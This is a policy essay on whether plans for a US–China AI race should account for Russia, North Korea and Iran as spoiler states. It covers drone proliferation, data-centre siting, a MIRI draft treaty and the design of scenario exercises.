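The Shahed drone shows how quickly a simple weapon can spread. Iran sold the design to Russia in 2022, and by 2026 North Koreans were helping to build it in Russia and Iran was asking for an improved version. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said in June 2025 that Russia had agreed to help North Korea make such drones at home. A UN arms embargo that Russia had voted for did not prevent any of this. Russia has also given Iran parts for drones that are guided through a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed, and Iran has passed the technology to its armed partners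 in the Middle East, according to the Middle East Institute.

Limits on frontier models or training chips would probably have little effect on cheap guided drones, which use neither. A shortage of trained people may limit their use more than a shortage of parts. About 400 of the 8,500 troops in a new North Korean contingent were drone operators, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in Népszava's *Észak-koreaiak ezrei dolgoznak az orosz dróngyárakban egy jelentés szerint*. If these operators go home and train others, North Korea will gain a skill that export controls cannot remove.

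### China as supplier and restraint

China can influence this trade more than any other country. The new Gerans use Chinese modems, and China makes far more drones and drone parts than anyone else. It accounts for well over 90 percent of North Korea's foreign trade, and before the 2026 war it bought about 90 percent of Iran's exported oil. It also hosts 20,000 to 70,000 North Korean workers, probably more than Russia. All three states can download Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese chips are Russia's most plausible replacement for Nvidia's.

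Some of this trade is probably government policy, but not all of it. Modems are cheap and widely sold, so a drone factory can get one without the Chinese government's approval. If Chinese satellite images have helped Iran aim its missiles, as has been reported, that would suggest a more deliberate choice, but The New Arab's *Are Russia and China helping Iran's military campaign?* (2026) notes that the evidence is disputed. China condemned the attacks on Iran but did not publicly offer military help.

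Chinese leaders have reasons to keep Russia and North Korea strong enough to distract the United States. North Korea also separates China from American troops in South Korea. But China would lose a great deal if either country escalated too far. A Korean war could bring American forces closer to the Chinese border and destroy the South Korean factories that make memory chips for Chinese companies and others. In November 2022, during the worst of the nuclear scare over Ukraine, Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons.

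On the public record, China has acted against nuclear use by its partners but tolerated almost everything else. It abstained in the 2024 vote on the UN panel and let Russia cast the veto. Népszava quotes the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as saying that China has enough influence to bring Putin to negotiations but that he has never seen it publicly press Russia to stop the war. Chinese officials may do more in private.

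A serious Chinese attempt to lead in AI could change these calculations in either direction:

- If China were slightly behind, it might welcome a crisis in Europe or the Middle East that distracted the United States. It might also let a partner attack an American project so that it could deny involvement.
- If China were ahead, it would have more to lose from disorder. The United States might blame China for a Russian or North Korean attack and retaliate against Chinese data centres.
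- With either outcome in sight, Chinese developers would want scarce chips for themselves, and the government might stop them from publishing their best models.

The last change would deprive Russia of its best source of models just as its neighbour, China, was becoming much more powerful. Russia might then start to see China as the leader it needed to restrain. China could reduce this danger by continuing to give Russia access to its models in return for Russian restraint.

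### A bloc or a set of bargains

Many Western officials describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a single axis, a description that best fits the relationship between Russia and North Korea. Their 2024 treaty promises military help if either is attacked, and more than 2,000 North Koreans have died fighting for Russia. Putin told a North Korean delegation in November 2026 that Russia would never forget their heroism, according to Yeni Şafak's *Putin hails North Korean troops' role in Kursk at Kremlin talks*.

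But that partnership has limits. Ukrainian military intelligence says North Korea suspended shipments of missiles and shells to Russia in October, after a Russian deputy foreign minister offered to ease tensions between the two Koreas. North Korea is also reportedly stalling on a request for 50,000 troops. Reuters could not verify the report (*Ukraine says North Korea temporarily halted missile shipments to ally Russia*), and Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such disputes. The report is also hard to reconcile with Zelensky's statement in mid-November that Russia was receiving dozens of North Korean missiles a month. Either the pause was brief or partial, or one of the two Ukrainian accounts is wrong.

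Iran is the better test of whether Russia acts as an ally or a trader, because Iran needed help and had little to offer in return. Russia did less than a true ally would have in June 2025, when it mostly issued statements, and the partnership treaty the two countries signed that January contains no promise to defend each other. But a pure trader would have charged for the satellite images Russia supplied in 2026, and there is no public sign of what Russia received for them.

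The length of the second war may explain the change. The 2025 war lasted 12 days, while the 2026 war led to the death of Iran's supreme leader and threatened to bring down a government friendly to Russia. *Russia Is Meddling for Meddling's Sake in the Middle East* (Smagin, 2026) argues that Russia's leaders wanted to avoid a precedent in which the United States and Israel pushed Russia out of Iran while it could do nothing. Russia also had its own reasons to keep American forces busy.

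Russia chose help that was easy to deny and required few resources, such as images, advice and drone shipments that seem to have been small. There is no public report that Russia sent troops or its own air-defence crews to protect Iran. These states look more like governments with a common enemy than a bloc, each willing to help another as long as doing so takes little effort or risk. That would still be enough for disruption that requires no more than that, such as sharing a satellite image, access to a company's network or a stolen AI model.

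## Whether plans for an AI race should include them

A planner can accept that Russia, North Korea and Iran could disrupt an AI race and still leave them out of the plan. Any plan has to ignore most of what could go wrong, and each extra government makes the plan harder to follow. If the United States and China each have three options, such as racing, slowing down and sabotaging the other, there are nine combinations to compare. Adding three countries with three options each raises the number to 243.

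Defences against China also cover much of what weaker states can do. A developer that can keep Chinese intelligence away from its model weights can probably keep North Korean hackers away too, and a spare electrical transformer is useful regardless of which state destroys the original. Few officials understand both AI and military strategy, and any time they spend on Iran leaves less for China, which has a real chance of building the leading system. In early versions of the *Intelligence Rising* game, teams without AI research seldom changed the outcome, which suggests that time spent on weaker states would often be wasted.

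One reason to include these states is that their motives differ from China's. China wants to win, so planners can predict much of its behaviour by asking what would help it catch up. This method gives wrong predictions for a state that cannot catch up. China would probably keep a stolen model to itself, while Russia might publish it and North Korea might sell it.

Outsiders can also upset a bargain between two rivals. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to slow down, and someone then sabotages an American data centre. In a model with only two countries, the culprit has to be China, so the agreement collapses. But suppose China had a 2 percent chance of carrying out such an attack that year and Russia had a 3 percent chance (both figures are invented). If one attack occurred, there would be about a 60 percent chance that Russia was responsible. The American government would need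 evidence before it blamed China, and the two governments would need a way to talk during the investigation.

Neither case settles in general whether plans should include the weaker states. A better test is whether including them would change a particular decision.

### Where to build and how well to guard

Including Russia and other nuclear-armed spoiler states in plans changes little for a data centre in Texas, because the most likely attacks are hacking, arson and smuggled drones, and China could use all three.

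Accounting for spoiler states can change the decision about whether to build a data centre in the Persian Gulf. Suppose a developer can save $5 billion by building a $50 billion site there instead of in America, and an Iranian attack would destroy half its value. Both the savings and the loss are invented for illustration. The developer breaks even if the chance of an attack over five years is 20 percent, or about 4.4 percent a year. At 3 percent a year the expected loss is about $3.5 billion, so the developer should build in the Gulf. At 5 percent it is about $5.7 billion, so America is the better choice. A planner who thought only about China would have put the chance of an attack near zero, because China buys oil from the Gulf and has no obvious reason to bomb it.

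A treaty could create a similar problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Gathering the chips together is partly meant to help other governments disable them if their owner cheated, but it would also make them easier to sabotage. The draft does not require sites to be far from cities, partly because Scher and colleagues expect that governments could shut down a cheater's data centre without much harm to people nearby. It is reasonable to expect that of a treaty member trying to limit the damage, but not of Iran in the middle of a war.

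Including Russia changes the required security level less, because a developer that meets RAND's SL5 to stop a top-priority Chinese operation has also met the standard for Russia. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) already takes this approach, calling for government data centres that handle sensitive data to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

The weaker states matter more if relations with China improve. Suppose the United States and China signed an agreement that made Chinese theft much less likely. A company that had chosen its security with only China in mind might then drop from SL4 to SL3 to save money. But the agreement would not bind Russia or North Korea, and both can mount the kind of operation that SL3 is not designed to stop.

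### Promising not to disarm anyone

A leading state that wants to avoid a preventive attack has to convince its rivals that it will not use its lead to destroy their nuclear forces. If the United States considered only China, it might offer private assurances and let Chinese inspectors visit a few factories. Russia would see none of this, and might even take a secret understanding between Washington and Beijing as a sign that they planned to divide the world between them.

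North Korea makes a public promise harder. The United States wants interceptors to stop North Korean missiles and, by Pimpale's figures, would fire four at each one. If North Korea put each of its roughly 60 warheads on a separate missile, stopping them would take about 240 interceptors. That defence could also help to disarm Russia. If a first strike destroyed 99 percent of Russia's 1,700 deployed warheads, only 17 would remain, and 68 interceptors would be enough to engage them if each were on its own missile. If the strike destroyed only 90 percent, 170 warheads would remain and the defence would run out of interceptors.

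A limit on interceptors would reassure Russia only if it came with limits on the drones and satellites that find submarines and launchers. China would want the same limits, and because its arsenal is much smaller, terms strict enough for China should be more than strict enough for Russia. Including Russia in the plans therefore mainly changes who must be able to check that the United States is keeping its word. What the United States is willing to promise changes if the plans also include North Korea.

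### A draft treaty and the states outside it

MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, somewhat less than developers used for leading open-weight models in 2025. It would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues want this halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

Only the United States and China would initially sit on the Executive Council that runs the treaty. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical staff. Other treaty members could recommend amendments, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues write that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include Russia, would join only if the treaty served their interests. They leave negotiators to decide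 who else gets a seat.

Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members might also stop them from renting chips or using models over the internet. If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or appeal to the Security Council, with sabotage or military attack as a last resort.

Leaving Russia outside may be unsafe even though it has few chips, because the draft's limit on training is low. By T1's count, Russia's chips could together reach it in about five days. The resulting model would be far from superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues chose the limit because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods. The larger problem is how long the halt would last, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, according to research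 they cite. If that continued for five years, a model that would take all of Russia's chips between six and seven years to train today would take them about ten days.

Progress would almost certainly slow, because treaty members would have stopped the relevant research and Russia would have to do most of it alone. But even if the number of operations fell by only a third each year, training time would fall to about six weeks after ten years. Kokotajlo and colleagues' argument that a small secret project would make tolerably slow progress works for a short pause but is much weaker for one that lasts decades.

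Russia would also be the hardest outsider to punish. It could veto Security Council action, as it did over the North Korea sanctions panel. Treaty members would agree not to retaliate against one another for justified attacks on AI sites, but Russia would have made no such promise. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex's supercomputers did not lead to nuclear war, so Russia might tolerate a limited attack. An American president who ordered one would still be taking a much greater risk than Ukraine, which was already fighting Russia.

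Barnett and Scher, also at MIRI, rate the risk of war as low under an international halt and high if the United States races to dominate AI. The low rating probably depends on Russia joining the halt, or at least accepting it.

The treaty could appeal to Russia because members would generally be free to buy AI chips for monitored sites, and sanctions now make chips difficult for Russia to buy. But Western governments would have to lift some of the sanctions they imposed over Ukraine, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to be in Russia to approve medium-sized training runs.

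A looser arrangement might be easier. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by it and admits IAEA inspectors. They suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan under an AI treaty. Russia could also follow the treaty's rules and admit inspectors without joining, perhaps with China carrying out most of the inspections. This would avoid the humiliation of signing a treaty that two other countries control, though the United States would have to trust China's reports.

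Leaving North Korea and Iran outside the AI treaty would be less dangerous. The chip bans and sanctions they would face resemble restrictions other countries already impose on them, and the United States and Israel have already used force against Iran. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea could mine and enrich its own uranium, whereas it has no realistic prospect of making advanced AI chips. It could still steal a model that treaty members were running, so members would have to keep guarding model weights after they stopped training new models.

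### The US–China dialogue

The official talks so far involve the same two countries as MIRI's treaty but have a much narrower goal. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to set up what the American government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It is supposed to include a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the Trump administration scheduled the first talks for November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to "non-state actors". That description leaves out states such as North Korea that might steal a dangerous model.

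An earlier attempt at talks on AI between the United States and China ended in 2024 after one meeting in Geneva. According to Kommersant's *Трамп и Си во время встречи в Вашингтоне обсудят угрозы от ИИ-агентов* (2026), the United States wanted to discuss the risks of AI, while China wanted it to lift its chip restrictions. The two governments did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because they have settled so little, there is a good argument for not inviting a third country until they have made some progress.

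The incident channel could help after an act of sabotage, because China could use it to quickly deny responsibility and offer evidence. The channel would not help the United States question Russia, but those two countries already exchange notices of missile launches through centres set up under a 1987 agreement, and could easily add AI incidents.

Russia's official response to the summit was restrained. Commenting on the extension of the US-China trade truce, not on AI, Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov called contact between the two countries' leaders "extremely important" and said Russia would keep watching, according to Life.ru's *Песков назвал чрезвычайно важными контакты Китая и США*. The clearest complaint came from the historian Andrei Sidorov, in an interview on Russian state television. He regretted that only two countries were taking part, but explained that they were the leaders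 in AI. Vesti's *Историк отметил важность участия России в диалоге США и Китая по вопросу ИИ* (2026) summarised his view as a call for Russia to join. Sidorov was not speaking for the government, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the government wants.

Russia has looked for influence elsewhere. It is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body created by China. Brazil and Indonesia are also founders, according to Vesti's *Захарова: Россия и Китай будут тесно взаимодействовать в области ИИ* (2026). China says that the UN should be the main forum for governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with the United States was enough (Xinhua's *Китай рассчитывает поддерживать коммуникацию с США* (2026)). Russia can agree with that position, although China is also negotiating without Russia.

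### Russia's objections at the United Nations

On 23 September, in the same week as the summit, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at a meeting France called. Russia's UN mission objected to discussing AI there and preferred specialised forums open to more countries. It argued that Western countries dominate the council and would probably use it to impose a self-serving approach that strengthened their lead, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026).

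The objection is odd, because Russia can veto any Security Council resolution that would impose such an approach. It makes more sense as a preference for forums where Russia has more supporters. In November a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. North Korea was a co-sponsor. CNews reports that the resolution calls for wider access to AI and warns against a few companies and states monopolising it. The resolution excludes military uses, which is consistent with Russia's votes against UN resolutions on military AI.

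The vote shows that Russia can find considerable support for its complaint about monopoly, though not from most of the countries that took part. It also suggests that Russia would probably make the same complaint about a treaty run by two governments, and many countries with no wish to disrupt anything might agree.

The United States is unlikely to accept a larger role for the UN. At the September meeting, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

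Russia, North Korea and Iran could all sign such a ban without giving up anything they admit to having. They already belong to the convention that prohibits biological weapons, but it has no inspection system, and the US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of breaking it. A narrow agreement would be an easy way to include these states, but it would do little to restrain them unless someone could check their compliance.

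### American threat assessments and AI strategy

American intelligence agencies watch Russia, North Korea and Iran closely. In their 2026 threat assessment, they find that selective cooperation among the three states and China increases the threat from each, according to ThePrint's *US annual threat assessment focuses on Iran, Pakistan, China and Russia* (2026). Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that all four were among the countries developing missiles that could threaten the United States (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). New Kerala's *US Intel Warns* quotes her estimate that the number of such missiles will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

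The assessment also covers AI at greater length than the 2024 and 2025 assessments did. It calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One (2026). But public accounts of it discuss AI mostly as a contest with China, and discuss the other three states mostly in connection with missiles, hacking and regional wars. An article in The National Interest (2026) praises the assessment for paying attention to all four adversaries but criticises it for being vague about their current cyber operations.

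The White House's AI strategy has a similar gap. *America's AI Action Plan* calls for the United States to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and to deny advanced chips to "foreign adversaries". Denying Russia chips would make it a weaker competitor in AI but would not stop it from acting as a spoiler. Between them, the intelligence agencies and the officials who write AI policy have most of the information needed to plan for this. They would need to ask what a state with few chips might do to an American AI project, and when.

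### One story and thirty stories

Scenario writers have a better excuse than government planners, because a story has to follow a single path. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that one of these states does something disruptive enough to change the plot. The figure is invented. Over five years, the chance is

1 − 0.97^5 = 14 percent.

A writer describing the most likely path can reasonably leave the event out, because there is an 86 percent chance it will not happen. If each writer instead picked a future at random, weighted by likelihood, the event should appear in about one story in seven. The table shows how often every story in a group would omit it.

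| Chance each year | Chance over five years | One story omits it | All of 10 omit it | All of 30 omit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 22% | 1% |
| 10% | 41% | 59% | 0.5% | 1 in 7 million |

If the chance of a serious disruption were 3 percent a year, ten stories without one would be unremarkable, but thirty would be very surprising. Readers might then conclude that the writers had underestimated the danger.

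That conclusion does not follow for real scenarios, because most writers try to describe the most likely path rather than pick a future at random. Thirty writers who all did this perfectly would all omit an event with a 14 percent chance. Writers also read each other's work and consult many of the same experts. If thirty scenarios contained only as much independent thinking as three, the chance that all would omit the event would be 63 percent. The event's yearly rate is also unknown. If it were 1 percent, it would be fairly ordinary for all thirty scenarios to omit the event, even if they were independent.

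Stories that follow only the likeliest path can lead readers to underestimate the chance of a surprise. If 20 unrelated surprises each have a 14 percent chance of happening over five years, the likeliest single path contains none of them, but the chance of avoiding all 20 is only about 5 percent. A government that prepared only for that path would almost certainly meet something it had not planned for. It would do better with one main scenario and several short variations, each with a rough probability, than with thirty versions of the same story.

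### Writing a spoiler into a scenario

A spoiler state in a plan needs a reason to act and a reason to stop. With neither, it is no different from a random disaster. The table gives starting points for each of the three states, based on their recent behaviour.

| State | Aim | Means | Trigger | What might buy it off | What might deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Keep a nuclear force that can survive an attack | A few skilled cyber operations, deniable sabotage and nuclear threats | Signs that a rival is mass-producing weapons that track submarines | Limits on those weapons that Russia can check | A good chance that investigators would identify it |
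| North Korea | Money and the survival of its government | Theft and employees under false names | An easy opportunity to steal a model | Relief from sanctions | Chinese pressure and frozen funds |
| Iran | An end to attacks on its territory | Drones in the Gulf and hacking of poorly protected equipment | A new round of strikes | A lasting ceasefire | Better air defences and the threat of retaliation |

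Spoiler states should have limited means that run out. In an exercise, a Russian team might get two major cyber operations a year, each with a stated chance of failure and of discovery. It should also receive poor information about American AI progress, as the real Russian government probably would. The American and Chinese teams should not learn immediately who attacked them.

The other teams should also be able to negotiate with the spoiler, because if they can only endure its attacks, they will learn only to build defences. If the Russian team can accept an inspection agreement, the others may learn what they would have to give up for it and whether China would object.

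A written scenario may need only one paragraph on a spoiler state, naming one action it takes, what led to it, and why it succeeded or failed. Writers can check whether the spoiler matters by removing it from a draft. If every important decision stays the same, the story is probably better without it.

Planning for spoilers can also exaggerate the threat they pose. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a study of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high, because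 the invasion supplied a believable cause. A convincingly detailed scenario of a Russian attack could mislead its readers in the same way.

Exaggerating the threat from Russia could do damage. A government that expects Russian sabotage may hide its AI projects, build more interceptors and refuse to talk, all of which would give Russian leaders more reason to fear it. Officials could also use an invented threat to justify racing faster.

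Exercises add a further distortion, because people playing Russia will want to do something. Organisers can reduce this by writing down their estimate of the chance of an attack beforehand and running the exercise several times, including once without the spoiler. They should also let the Russian team wait without penalty, and report how often it waited.
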